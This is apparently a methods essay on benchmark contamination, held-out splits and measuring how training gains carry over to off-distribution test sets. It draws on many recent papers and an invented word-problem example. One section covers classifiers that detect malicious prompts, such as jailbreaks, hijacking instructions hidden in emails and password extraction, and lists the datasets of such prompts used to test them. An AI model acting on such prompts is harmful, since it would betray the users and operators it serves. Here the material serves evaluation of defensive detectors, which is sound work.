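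In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found no such effect on scores when models had to write out solutions. They pretrained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, the models solved hardly more problems than models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. Yet even a single copy made the reference solutions noticeably more probable to the model, though it hardly changed how many problems the model solved.

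The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement. A slight shift in probabilities can be enough for a model to pick the right option on a multiple-choice question, while a written solution has to stay correct over many steps. The invented word problems are closer to written solutions. However, Schaeffer and colleagues' models could solve almost nothing without contamination. A capable model may nearly solve many problems, and one draw could be enough for it to solve them.

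The timing of a draw also matters. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted questions and other texts only in the first quarter of pretraining, the final model did not retain them. Insertions in the last quarter produced stronger memorisation than insertions spread over the whole run. An older study, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), found that even 12 repetitions of a benchmark question can stop having an effect after enough further training on new text. A tail problem drawn at step 10 may therefore inflate the final score less than one drawn just before the end. Since the log records the step of each draw, a developer can compare early and late draws, but with only 91 drawn problems, only a large difference would stand out.

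Developers who can't measure the effect can decide before training how much overlap to accept. If each draw adds 15 points to an item's chance of success, the overlap has to stay below 6.7% to keep inflation below 1 point. In a pool of 20,000 problems, that allows about 1,400 draws with replacement. If each draw adds only 4 points, the limit is 25%, or about 5,800 draws.

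## Overlap that removing the tail from the sampler does not cure

Removing the tail from the sampler stops training from drawing those 500 entries, but training can still draw the same problem if the pool also stores it somewhere else. Suppose one tail problem in the invented example has a copy among the first 19,500 problems. Over 4,000 draws, training has a 19% chance of drawing the copy, about the same as its chance of drawing the original before the developer removed the tail. With three copies, the chance of drawing at least one is 46%.

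### Five levels of disjointness

Two sets of items can be disjoint at several levels:

- **Identifier:** no entry in the list belongs to both sets.
- **Exact text:** no wording appears in both.
- **Near-duplicate:** no item in one set is a light edit or paraphrase of an item in the other.
- **Template:** no fill-in-the-blanks pattern or generating program produced items in both.
- **Source:** the two sets come from different authors, collections or production processes.

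Suppose the tail contains this invented problem: "Maya buys 3 notebooks at 4 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?" Each training problem below passes one level and fails the next.

| Training problem (invented) | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The same words, stored as problem 7,204 | Identifier | Exact text |
| "Maya pays for three 4-dollar notebooks with a 20-dollar note. What change is she due?" | Exact text | Near-duplicate |
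| "Omar buys 5 pens at 2 dollars each and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does he get?" | Near-duplicate | Template |
| "A tank holds 90 litres and leaks 6 litres an hour. After how many hours is it empty?", by the same author | Template | Source |

A model trained on either of the Maya problems can memorise the answer 8 and reuse it. Omar's answer is 40, so his problem can teach at most the recipe of multiplying and then subtracting from the note. The tank problem shares only the author's habits, such as whole-number answers. A tail always fails at the source level, because it comes from the same pool as the training data.

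A developer has to check each level separately, because passing a later level doesn't guarantee passing the earlier ones. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) tested models that assign product codes to lines in government purchase records. One split holds out whole suppliers, but some texts still appear on both sides because different suppliers list the same product.

### The same text under two identifiers

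Autoformalisation translates a problem from ordinary language into formal logic that a solver can process. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether such a translation is equivalent to a reference. Their benchmark has 950 translations of 197 problems, and none of the problem identifiers occur in the training data. But when they compared the problems' text, they found that 298 of the 950 translations (31.4%) were of problems whose statements appeared word for word in the training data. These repeats came from 34 statements that had received new identifiers when the team built its data in two passes. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the training and evaluation problems "strictly disjoint", which is true only of the identifiers.

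The overlap had little effect on the score, which was 0.961 on all 950 rows and 0.955 on the 652 rows with new text. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random correct translation above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

This is probably because the repeated statements didn't reveal the answers. The model judges a problem together with a translation, and in 254 of the 298 overlapping rows the translation was new. When Singh and colleagues showed the model only the problem, it scored 0.521, so recognising a problem would have helped little.

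The score on the overlapping rows alone was 0.982, but that isn't a clean measure of memorisation because those rows are not a random subset of the benchmark, unlike the tail items that a uniform sampler draws. About 17% of the overlapping rows are wrong translations, compared with 32% of the other rows, and they may be easier to judge.

Repeated text made a much larger difference in Gupta's purchase records. Organisations keep buying the same things, so under a random split about 61% of test rows had text that also appeared in the training set. On the California data, a simple word-based classifier found the right code for 56.0% of lines with repeated text and 31.9% of lines with new text. Here the text is the whole question, and an item usually gets the same code when someone buys it again. Frequently bought items may also be easier to classify, which would account for part of the difference.

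Because of the overlap, the random split of one of the two datasets could not separate a fine-tuned language model from a method that copies the code of the most similar training line. The three other splits put the language model 2.3 to 3.6 points ahead. A shuffled tail of purchase lines would have the same problem as the random split, even if training never drew from it.

### Near-duplicates and paraphrases

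Checks for identical files miss copies with small changes. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) reports an audit of infant recordings in which no training file exactly matched a test file, but comparing the audio revealed 13 pairs in one collection that were the same recording exported twice.

Looser checks find more overlap, but they can also flag false matches. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of data-centre hardware, reduces each image to a 64-bit code and groups images whose codes differ from a central image's code by at most 6 bits. By this measure, a random split would leave 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in training.

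In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) tried a similar code on children's chest X-rays, and it flagged about 93% of the test set. Chest X-rays have similar layouts, so the code matched images from different patients. A closer comparison of the pixels found no near-duplicates at the main threshold. A developer should look at some of the pairs a detector flags before trusting it.

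Paraphrases are even harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for what they call semantic duplicates. These may look different from a test problem, but a model that learns to solve them can also solve the test problem. Of several standard filters they tried on the duplicates they found, the best removed 6.5% of those for CodeForces problems (competitive programming) and 0.3% of those for MBPP problems (short Python tasks).

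They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded, so memorising individual puzzles explains little of the rise. On MBPP, exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 points on the duplicated half and 9 on the other, which suggests that the model also memorised some items.

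Removing near-duplicates of the tail therefore solves only part of the problem. The model will still score higher on the tail by learning patterns shared across the whole pool.

### A shortcut shared by the whole pool

Vangala and colleagues found an extreme case of such a pattern in a widely used set of chest X-rays, labelled as showing pneumonia or not. They trained a classifier whose only inputs were properties of the image files, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings.

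They first tested it by cross-validation within the training pool, dividing the pool into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two labels, was 0.992. They then trained it on the pool and tested it on the dataset's official test split, where it scored 0.496, about the same as guessing.

What the classifier learned was almost entirely specific to the training pool. Whoever prepared the pool's files had evidently stored or processed the two classes differently, and the classifier learned to recognise that difference, which did not help on the official test split.

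A random tail would have hidden the failure. Holding out a random tail is like running one round of the cross-validation, so the file-property classifier would have scored about 0.99 on the tail too. Removing the tail from the sampler and checking it for duplicates would not have helped, because the shortcut also works on images the model has not seen.

Vangala and colleagues also ran a more general test for differences between two sets, training a second classifier to tell whether an image came from the training pool or the official test split. It scored 0.697 overall and 0.898 on healthy patients, where 0.5 is chance. The same test on two parts of the training pool gave only 0.542. A developer can use this test to confirm that a tail matches its pool, but a good match also means that the tail shares the pool's shortcuts.

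The experiment shows that a shortcut was available, but it doesn't establish that ordinary image classifiers rely on it. The eight pretrained image models in the study had balanced accuracies between 0.77 and 0.83 on the official test split, so they had learned something that generalised to it. It is also unclear from the released data why the two splits differ.

### Holding out whole groups

Group-level splitting keeps related items on the same side of the split. The developer labels each item with its group, such as its template, author or scenario. The developer then shuffles the groups and moves whole groups into the tail until the tail is large enough, so training never draws an item from a group in the tail.

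One cost is precision, because results on items from the same group tend to be similar. If each group has *m* items and the results on two items from the same group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

Suppose the invented pool came from 400 templates with 50 problems each. A grouped tail of 500 problems would then contain only 10 templates. If results on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error at *p* = 0.5 would rise from 2.2 to 5.4 points, about what 85 independent problems would give.

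A few held-out groups may also represent the pool badly. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reading forms and tables, has 70 page templates with 100 documents each and holds out 11 of the templates for testing. The training templates have one to eight regions per page, but the test templates have only four to six. The share of documents from a given field, such as finance or utilities, differs by as much as 26.5 percentage points between training and test.

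Grouping by several properties at once can make a split impossible. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) evaluates a system that converts database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. In its original split, 72% of test items shared a reference answer with a training item. Grouping by reference answer removed this overlap and left 664 groups to divide. But grouping by both reference answer and documentation family would have put 96% of the items in one group, because if item A shares an answer with B, and B shares a family with C, all three have to stay together. The final split therefore groups by answer alone, and most documentation families in the test set also appear in training.

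The more broadly a developer groups related problems, the less the tail resembles a random sample of the pool. Most problems drawn at random from the pool use templates that appear in the training data, whereas a grouped tail contains only new templates. The tail can still be in-distribution if the same process produced all the templates, but it estimates performance on new templates, not on new problems from the existing mix. In the extreme case, the developer holds out a whole dataset or source, and the test set is no longer a tail.

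In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built test sets of both kinds. They trained a guard model to check an AI agent's actions against written policies, such as a limit on transfer size. The training data came from 698 simulated scenarios. They grouped together scenarios whose names differ only in the final number. One test set contains 187 new scenarios from 81 groups that also appear in the training pool, and the other contains 67 scenarios from 62 groups that don't.

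The set with familiar groups tests how the guard handles more scenarios of the kind it trained on. The set with unfamiliar groups is a harder test of whether what the guard learned carries over, but it has fewer scenarios. Shang and colleagues call it "out-of-domain", though they acknowledge that groups based on names may not match real differences in subject.

Both sets also use the same simulator and the same ten families of policy templates as the training data. Test requests shared little wording with training requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity to the closest training request was 0.05. For policy clauses it was 0.22, probably because of the shared templates. Good results on either set would not show that the guard can enforce a new type of policy.

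### Which levels to check for which claim

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 time-series datasets, illustrates why the right split depends on the claim being tested. One dataset is meant to test whether models can recognise hand movements in people they haven't trained on, so nobody should appear in both the training and test data, but all five participants do. In a related dataset, the task is to identify which of the five people made a recording. The same people therefore have to appear in both the training and test data, with test recordings from a new session, but the published split divides a single session per person.

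The same reasoning applies to claims about what a model has learned from a pool:

| Level | Claim about item memorisation: drawn against undrawn items | Claim about general skill: training data against test items |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Disjoint | Disjoint |
| Exact text | Disjoint | Disjoint |
| Near-duplicate | Disjoint | Disjoint |
| Template | Shared | Disjoint |
| Source | Shared | Disjoint |

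For a claim about item memorisation, the drawn and undrawn items should share templates and a source, because a difference in either could also change the score. Copies of drawn items among the undrawn ones make memorisation look weaker than it is. In the invented run where training drew 91 tail problems, the drawn problems scored 15.2 points higher than the undrawn ones. If one in ten of the undrawn problems had a copy among the drawn ones, and that copy helped as much as training on the problem itself, the true effect would be 16.9 points.

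To support a claim about general skill, the developer has to compare the test items with the training pool by text and by meaning, even when the items have new templates and a new source. Writers of word problems borrow from each other, and a collection from another source may contain some of the pool's problems.

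## What makes a second test set off-distribution

Whether a second test set is off-distribution depends on the process that produced its items. Removing copies of the pool's problems from the set only makes the remaining items new to training.

Whether a test set is off-distribution also depends on the training pool. In the invented example, the 500 problems from another source are off-distribution for the developer's pool of 20,000. If another developer trained on a pool from that other source, those 500 problems would be in-distribution and the first developer's held-out tail would be off-distribution.

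A language model also learns from more than one body of data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new data, distinguishes between pretraining, fine-tuning and test data, and looks for shifts between them. A test set can therefore differ from the fine-tuning data but resemble the pretraining data. For example, a famous mathematics benchmark may be unrelated to the developer's pool, yet its questions and solutions may appear on many of the web pages used in pretraining.

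Such a set can still help show whether an improvement carries over beyond the pool, since the base model had the same pretraining. But it can't show that the model can solve problems it has never seen in any form. Fine-tuning may also help the model recall solutions from pretraining, which would look like a general skill.

### Inputs, answers, difficulty and task

If *x* is a question and *y* its correct answer, the process behind a set of items has two parts:

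$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The first part is how often each question comes up, and the second is which answer counts as correct for it. The review calls a change in the first part covariate shift, a change in the second label shift, and a change in both full shift. (Other researchers use "label shift" for a change in how common each answer is.)

For a test of general skill, it also helps to separate out changes in difficulty and changes of task. Harder questions are formally just a change in *p*(*x*), but they usually lower every model's score, including the base model's. A change of task alters what the model has to do. The table shows how each change might affect the earlier problem, in which Maya buys 3 notebooks at 4 dollars each, pays with a 20-dollar note and gets 8 dollars in change.

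| What changes | Item in the second set (invented) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "Omar cuts three 4-metre pieces from a 20-metre rope. How much rope remains?" | 8 metres |
| Correct answers | The same words, from a source where listed prices exclude a 10% sales tax | 6.80 dollars |
| Difficulty | "Maya buys 3 notebooks at 4 dollars each and 2 pens at 1.50 dollars each, gets 10% off and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?" | 6.50 dollars |
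| Task | "Maya expects 16 dollars in change. What mistake has she made?" | She counted only one notebook |

The rope problem is the best test of whether the model learned something specific to the pool, because anyone who can solve the original problem should also be able to solve the rope problem. A model could fail the taxed version, however, because it learned the pool's rule perfectly.

Chen and colleagues changed the answers to competition problems by rewriting them around false rules, such as defining average speed as time divided by distance. Their 7B model, trained with reinforcement learning, solved 74.8% of the ordinary problems and 41.2% of the rewritten ones. In the failures they analysed, the model used the familiar rule instead of the stated one.

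However, the rewritten problems came from only part of the ordinary set and contain an extra instruction, so they may also be harder. Chen and colleagues don't give the base model's score on them either. The base model may have had the same habit, in which case the drop isn't evidence about the reinforcement learning.

Difficulty alone can produce a large gap in accuracy. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had a language model sort problems into five difficulty levels. Before further training, the 7B model solved 95.5% of the easiest problems and 52.0% of the hardest. If a developer's pool contained only the easiest level and the second test set only the hardest, the gap would be 43.5 points before training began.

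### Malicious prompts from unseen datasets

Real datasets usually differ in several of these ways at once. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to talk a language model out of its safety rules or to hijack it with instructions hidden in an email. The study combined 18 public datasets, for a total of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Its main classifier was a linear model that used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers the language model computes as it reads a prompt.

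Fomin scored the classifier by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, as with the earlier ranking scores.

In cross-validation, where the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. On held-out rows from six of the sources used in training, it was 0.997. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. The AUC over all these tests was 0.912.

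The classifier put 0.4% of malicious–benign pairs in the wrong order in cross-validation and 8.8% on unseen datasets, 22 times the rate. Three other language models gave AUCs of at least 0.998 in cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 on unseen datasets.

A random tail of the combined pool would have hidden this drop, as it would have hidden the file-property shortcut in the chest X-rays. Part of the problem is that 11 of the 17 datasets in the leave-one-out test (Fomin merged two of the original 18) are entirely malicious or entirely benign. A classifier that recognises a business email from the Enron collection can label it benign without testing for an attack. A second classifier, trained on the same activations to identify the source dataset, was right 89.1% of the time.

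Such shortcuts may not cause the whole drop. When Fomin removed 14 shortcut-like features from a related classifier, its AUC barely changed. A 12.5-point accuracy gap also remained across five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and benign prompts. The pooled AUC may slightly understate performance, because it compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers that may not use the same scale.

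The result also depended heavily on which dataset was missing. For six datasets with official test splits, Fomin compared accuracy on held-out rows with accuracy when the whole dataset was unseen:

| Dataset | Main content | Held-out rows | Dataset unseen | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
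| qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-playing | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Benign business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Attempts to override instructions | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | Manipulated context | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, and the deepset test split has only 116, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful. But a developer who used only safeguard as an outside set would have concluded that the classifier generalises almost perfectly, while using only jayavibhav would have suggested that it had mostly learned to recognise its sources.

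### Distance from the pool

An unseen dataset may still closely resemble one used in training. When Fomin left out whole categories of datasets instead of one dataset at a time, accuracy on directly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category are similar, so leaving out only one was a fairly mild test. Accuracy on jailbreaks fell by just one point.

Distance is therefore a matter of degree, and it also has a direction. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks by training on ones with three and five tines. A fork with four tines is new but lies between familiar cases, while a fork with six lies outside the familiar range in one respect. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several respects. All three are off-distribution, but a failure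 on the four-tined fork would be much more surprising than one on the wooden fork.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how gains change with distance. They took 44,785 problems and used an embedding model to divide them into three clusters. Their training set was the 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one cluster. They sorted the other 42,785 by distance from the centre of the training set, cut the list into five equal bins and picked 80 random problems from each. They then trained models with reinforcement learning on the 2,000 problems and compared them with their base models:

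| Bin | Gain, 3B model | Gain, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| 2 | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| 3 | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| 5 (farthest) | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow set of problems actively harms performance on distant ones. The individual bins are too small to support this. With 80 problems, each is worth 1.25 points, so the 7B model's loss in the farthest bin amounts to two problems. Suppose training changed the result on 15% of the problems in a bin, some for better and some for worse. The standard error of the gain would be about

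$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{80}}=4.3\text{ points}$$

Both losses in the farthest bin are then compatible with no change, and even the 7.25-point gain in the nearest bin is less than two standard errors from zero.

The trend is more convincing than any single bin. Both models' gains fall with every increase in distance, and if distance made no difference, five gains would land in this order only once in 120 times. But the 3B and 7B models were tested on the same problems, so their results aren't independent. Gains probably shrink with distance in this experiment, but it's unclear how fast or whether they turn negative.

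Embedding distance mainly reflects what texts are about, so two problems with the same solution method can be far apart if one is about trains and the other about interest rates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another embedding model could have produced different boundaries. Their nearest bin also isn't a substitute for a tail split, because they trained on the most central problems in the cluster and the remaining ones are all less central.

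### Harder instances, combined skills and new strategies

A single number for distance doesn't tell a developer what the model failed to carry over. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, instead divide off-distribution mathematics problems into three types:

- **Exploratory:** harder instances of a familiar problem. A model trains on counting rectangles inside an octagon and is then tested on a twelve-sided polygon.
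- **Compositional:** problems that combine skills the model learned separately. A model trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and on finding the roots of polynomials, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **Transformative:** problems that look familiar but need a new strategy. A model trains on counting possible words by listing cases, and then gets a version where it's much easier to count too many and subtract the invalid ones.

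Sun and colleagues used computer programs to generate all the problems from 40 templates, which gave them close control over what changes. For each type, they built a training set, an in-distribution test set and an off-distribution test set. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time.

Exploratory problems showed the most transfer. On logic puzzles, in-distribution accuracy rose from 30% to 91%, and accuracy on harder puzzles reached 83%. Transfer was weaker in geometry, where accuracy rose 31 points in-distribution and 8 points off-distribution. On the hardest level of greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even after the model was trained on all four easier levels.

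Combining skills was harder. Accuracy on rotating polygons, for example, rose from 13% to 69%, but gains on problems that combined two trained skills were typically below 6 points. In follow-up experiments in the same paper, some closely related pairs gained 7.5 to 15 points, so the result depends on which skills are combined.

On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy often remained at 0%. In one case, training seems to have reduced accuracy on the transformative version. On matrix rank problems, in-distribution accuracy rose 56 points, while transformative accuracy fell 30 points from a base score of 70%.

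These three results would support different conclusions about the same training method. A developer whose second set contained only harder logic puzzles would conclude that training had produced a general skill, while one whose set required new strategies would conclude that it had produced almost none. The second conclusion would be too harsh if the developer only wanted the model to apply a known strategy reliably, because inventing a new one is arguably a different task, even when the question looks similar.

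*OMEGA* also shows that a test set can be off-distribution without coming from a different author or collection. The same programs produced the training and test problems, but with different settings.

### Whether one result predicts another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that does well on one outside set also does well on others. They studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned several open language models on either the SNLI or the MNLI dataset and tested them on seven others.

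OPT 30B, fine-tuned on 128 examples from SNLI, scored 96.1% on SNLI, 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where chance is 50%. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. It was originally a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, so the change of task may explain some of the low score.

Simply correlating the scores on two outside sets would be misleading, because both tend to rise as a model gets better at the task in general. Boglioni and colleagues therefore removed the part of each score that in-distribution performance could predict. At each checkpoint *t* of a training run, they calculated a residual for every outside set *d*:

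$$e_{d,t}=s_{d,t}-f_d(s_{\text{in},t})$$

Here *s* is a score and *f<sub>d</sub>* is a curve fitted to predict the score on set *d* from the in-distribution score. A positive residual means that the model did better on that set than the curve predicted. They then measured how closely the residuals for two sets rose and fell together, using a partial correlation between −1 and 1.

The correlations between test sets showed no overall pattern. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the partial correlation between SNLI and PAWS was 0.78 for SmolLM 3B and −0.88 for OLMo2 32B. The correlations also depended on the training data. SmolLM 3B had positive correlations for every pair of sets after fine-tuning on MNLI, but several negative ones after fine-tuning on SNLI. Larger models weren't more consistent than smaller ones.

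Individual correlations can be large by chance, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and a few runs therefore contain less independent evidence than the number of checkpoints suggests. The fitted curves explained only about 62% of the variation in scores on average. The study covers a single task with very small training sets, and the models may have seen some of the test sets in pretraining. It gives no reason to assume that one outside set can represent the others, though it doesn't establish that outside sets are always unrelated.

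A single outside set shows whether the improvement carried over to that set, but not whether it would carry over to others. Several sets that differ from the pool in known ways are much more useful. For the invented pool, the developer could collect one set with new subjects but the same calculations, another with more steps per problem, and a third from a different country's textbooks. Averaging the three scores would hide where the improvement stops, which is the most useful information they provide.

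### Conditions for a comparable set

An outside set is useful for comparison only if it differs mainly in the source of its items. The task must stay the same, so the developer should define it before looking at the results. If the task is to solve word problems with numerical answers, problems about ropes and interest rates both belong to it, but explaining someone else's mistake does not.

Scoring and answer format have to match too. Suppose every answer in the pool is a whole number and the other source uses fractions. A checker that compares text would mark "0.5" wrong when the answer key has "1/2", and the lower score would look like a failure to generalise. Boglioni and colleagues avoided a similar problem by removing every sentence pair labelled "neutral", so all their datasets had the same two possible answers.

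The developer also needs to know how difficult the set is for the base model. In the invented example, the base model solves 40% of the tail and 38% of the problems from the other source, so the two sets are about equally difficult on average. But the base model would also score 38% if the other source consisted of 190 trivial problems and 310 impossible ones, and then no amount of training could raise the score. The developer could detect this by having the base model answer each problem several times, because it would solve each one either every time or never.

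The developer should report the base model's score on every set, since a reader needs it to judge how much the model could have improved. Chen and colleagues report only the gains for their five distance bins. If their base models already solved nearly all the problems in the farthest bin, or hardly any, the gains there would have been small even if the training had taught a general skill.

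## Computing the gap

Testing the base model and the trained model on both test sets gives four scores to compare. In the invented example, the base model solves 40% of the tail and 38% of the problems from the other source, and the trained model solves 70% and 44%.

### Raw gap, gap in gains and retention

Write *T* for the trained model's score and *B* for the base model's, on the in-distribution set (in) or the off-distribution set (off):

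$$\text{raw gap}=T_{\text{in}}-T_{\text{off}}$$

$$\text{gap in gains}=(T_{\text{in}}-B_{\text{in}})-(T_{\text{off}}-B_{\text{off}})$$

$$\text{retention}=\frac{T_{\text{off}}-B_{\text{off}}}{T_{\text{in}}-B_{\text{in}}}$$

The raw gap in the example is 26 points, but 2 of those points existed before training. Training added 30 points on the tail and 6 on the other source, so the gap in gains is 24. Retention, the gain on the other source divided by the gain on the tail, is 6/30, or 0.2.

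A retention of 1 means the whole gain carried over, and a negative retention usually means training lowered the off-distribution score. The ratio is useful only if the in-distribution gain is clearly above zero. Sagtani and Garg's gains of 0.22 points in-distribution and 0.33 points off-distribution would give a retention of 1.5, but the interval for the in-distribution gain includes zero, so the ratio could be almost anything.

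All these figures include the 91 tail problems that the sampler drew for training. On the 409 undrawn problems, the trained model scored 67.2%. To redo the calculation, the developer needs the base model's score on the same 409 problems, which they can look up if they saved its result on every item. If they saved only the total, they can assume that the base model also solved 40% of the undrawn problems, because the sampler chose the drawn ones at random. That assumption would typically be off by about 1 point.

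| Measure (invented example) | Whole tail | Undrawn tail problems |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 26 points | 23.2 points |
| In-distribution gain | 30 points | 27.2 points |
| Off-distribution gain | 6 points | 6 points |
| Gap in gains | 24 points | 21.2 points |
| Retention | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Papers differ in how they use these words. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) define retention as the test gain minus the training gain, which would be −24 points in the example.

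### Low scores that are real gains

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to do four types of household chore in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They then tested it on new instances of those four types (in-distribution) and on two types left out of training (off-distribution).

They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a variant they call Meta-RL, in which the model gets up to three attempts at each task and writes a reflection after each failure. The table gives success rates in percent, with gains over prompting in points:

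| Type of chore | In training? | Prompting | RL | Gain, RL | Meta-RL | Gain, Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Yes | 91.9 | 95.5 | 3.6 | 97.7 | 5.8 |
| Examine an object under a light | Yes | 52.9 | 83.0 | 30.1 | 100.0 | 47.1 |
| Clean an object and place it | Yes | 48.4 | 67.9 | 19.5 | 90.2 | 41.8 |
| Heat an object and place it | Yes | 44.8 | 86.6 | 41.8 | 89.5 | 44.7 |
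| Cool an object and place it | No | 42.8 | 58.1 | 15.3 | 81.0 | 38.2 |
| Place two objects | No | 21.2 | 36.0 | 14.8 | 50.2 | 29.0 |

The RL model's scores of 58.1% and 36.0% on the unseen chores are each about 15 points higher than with prompting, although Jiang and colleagues describe them as a weakness. If each type of chore counts equally, the RL model's raw gap is 36.2 points, of which 27.5 existed before training because the unseen chores were harder. The remaining 8.7 points are the gap in gains, and retention is 0.63. For Meta-RL, the raw gap is 28.8 points, but the gap in gains is 1.3 points and retention is 0.96.

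These figures are rough. The table doesn't give the number of test tasks or attempts behind each score. The paper also uses several prompting methods elsewhere but doesn't identify the one used here, and a weaker prompt would make every gain look larger.

Piao and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents that improve by rewriting their own written instructions while the model's weights stay fixed. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, agents with such instructions scored 17.5 to 30 points lower on test tasks than on training tasks. But an agent with no instructions also scored 15 points lower on the test tasks. Subtracting those 15 points shows that the instructions raised scores on training tasks by 2.5 to 15 points more than on test tasks. There were 40 test tasks, so a difference of 2.5 points is equivalent to one test task.

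### Points and percentages

A rise from 20% to 40% is a gain of 20 percentage points, or a relative gain of 100%. If the two test sets have different base scores, the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

*π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to improve two robot-control models, π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub>, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements for a robot arm. Both models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The in-distribution test covered 4,352 simulated pick-and-place tasks. The off-distribution tests changed the visual surroundings, the objects and instructions, or the physical starting conditions. The training method has two versions, Flow-SDE and Flow-Noise, which add randomness to the robot's movements in different ways.

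| Model and method | In-distribution success | Off-distribution success | Gains in points (in, off) | Relative gains (in, off) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0</sub>, Flow-SDE | 38.4% → 78.8% | 18.1% → 39.3% | 40.4, 21.2 | 105%, 117% | 0.52 |
| π<sub>0</sub>, Flow-Noise | 38.4% → 77.8% | 18.1% → 36.9% | 39.4, 18.8 | 103%, 104% | 0.48 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, Flow-SDE | 40.1% → 90.9% | 26.4% → 49.3% | 50.8, 22.9 | 127%, 87% | 0.45 |
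| π<sub>0.5</sub>, Flow-Noise | 40.1% → 89.7% | 26.4% → 53.4% | 49.6, 27.0 | 124%, 102% | 0.54 |

For π<sub>0</sub> with Flow-SDE, the off-distribution gain is about half the in-distribution gain in points, but it is larger relative to the base score. The off-distribution base score is lower, so the same gain in points is a larger relative gain. The ratio of the off-distribution relative gain to the in-distribution one is the retention multiplied by *B*<sub>in</sub>/*B*<sub>off</sub>, which is 0.52 × 38.4/18.1, or about 1.1.

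Chen, Liu and colleagues use relative gains to argue that the improvement carried over well. They report that Flow-SDE raised the success of π<sub>0.5</sub> by 126.7% in-distribution and "similarly" by 102.3% off-distribution. In their results, however, 102.3% is the off-distribution gain for Flow-Noise, and the gain for Flow-SDE is 86.7%.

The choice of scale also affects the paper's explanation of where the training fell short. The paper singles out the tests with new visual surroundings because their relative gain was lower than the in-distribution gain, and suggests the cause was freezing the part of the model that processes images. In absolute terms, though, π<sub>0.5</sub> trained with Flow-SDE gained 27.8 points on the visual tests, more than on the tests with new objects and instructions (17.9) or new starting conditions (23.0). The visual tests had the highest base score of the three,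 40.2%, which alone makes their relative gain look small.

A third option is to measure the share of failures that training removed. For π<sub>0</sub> with Flow-SDE, this is 66% in-distribution and 26% off-distribution, which makes the off-distribution improvement look even weaker than it does in points. None of these scales is the correct one. In the invented example they agree fairly well because the base scores, 40% and 38%, are close. The relative gains are 75% and 16%, and training removed 50% and 10% of failures. A developer can avoid most of the disagreement between scales by choosing, when possible, an outside set with a base score close to the tail's.

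### Ceilings and floors

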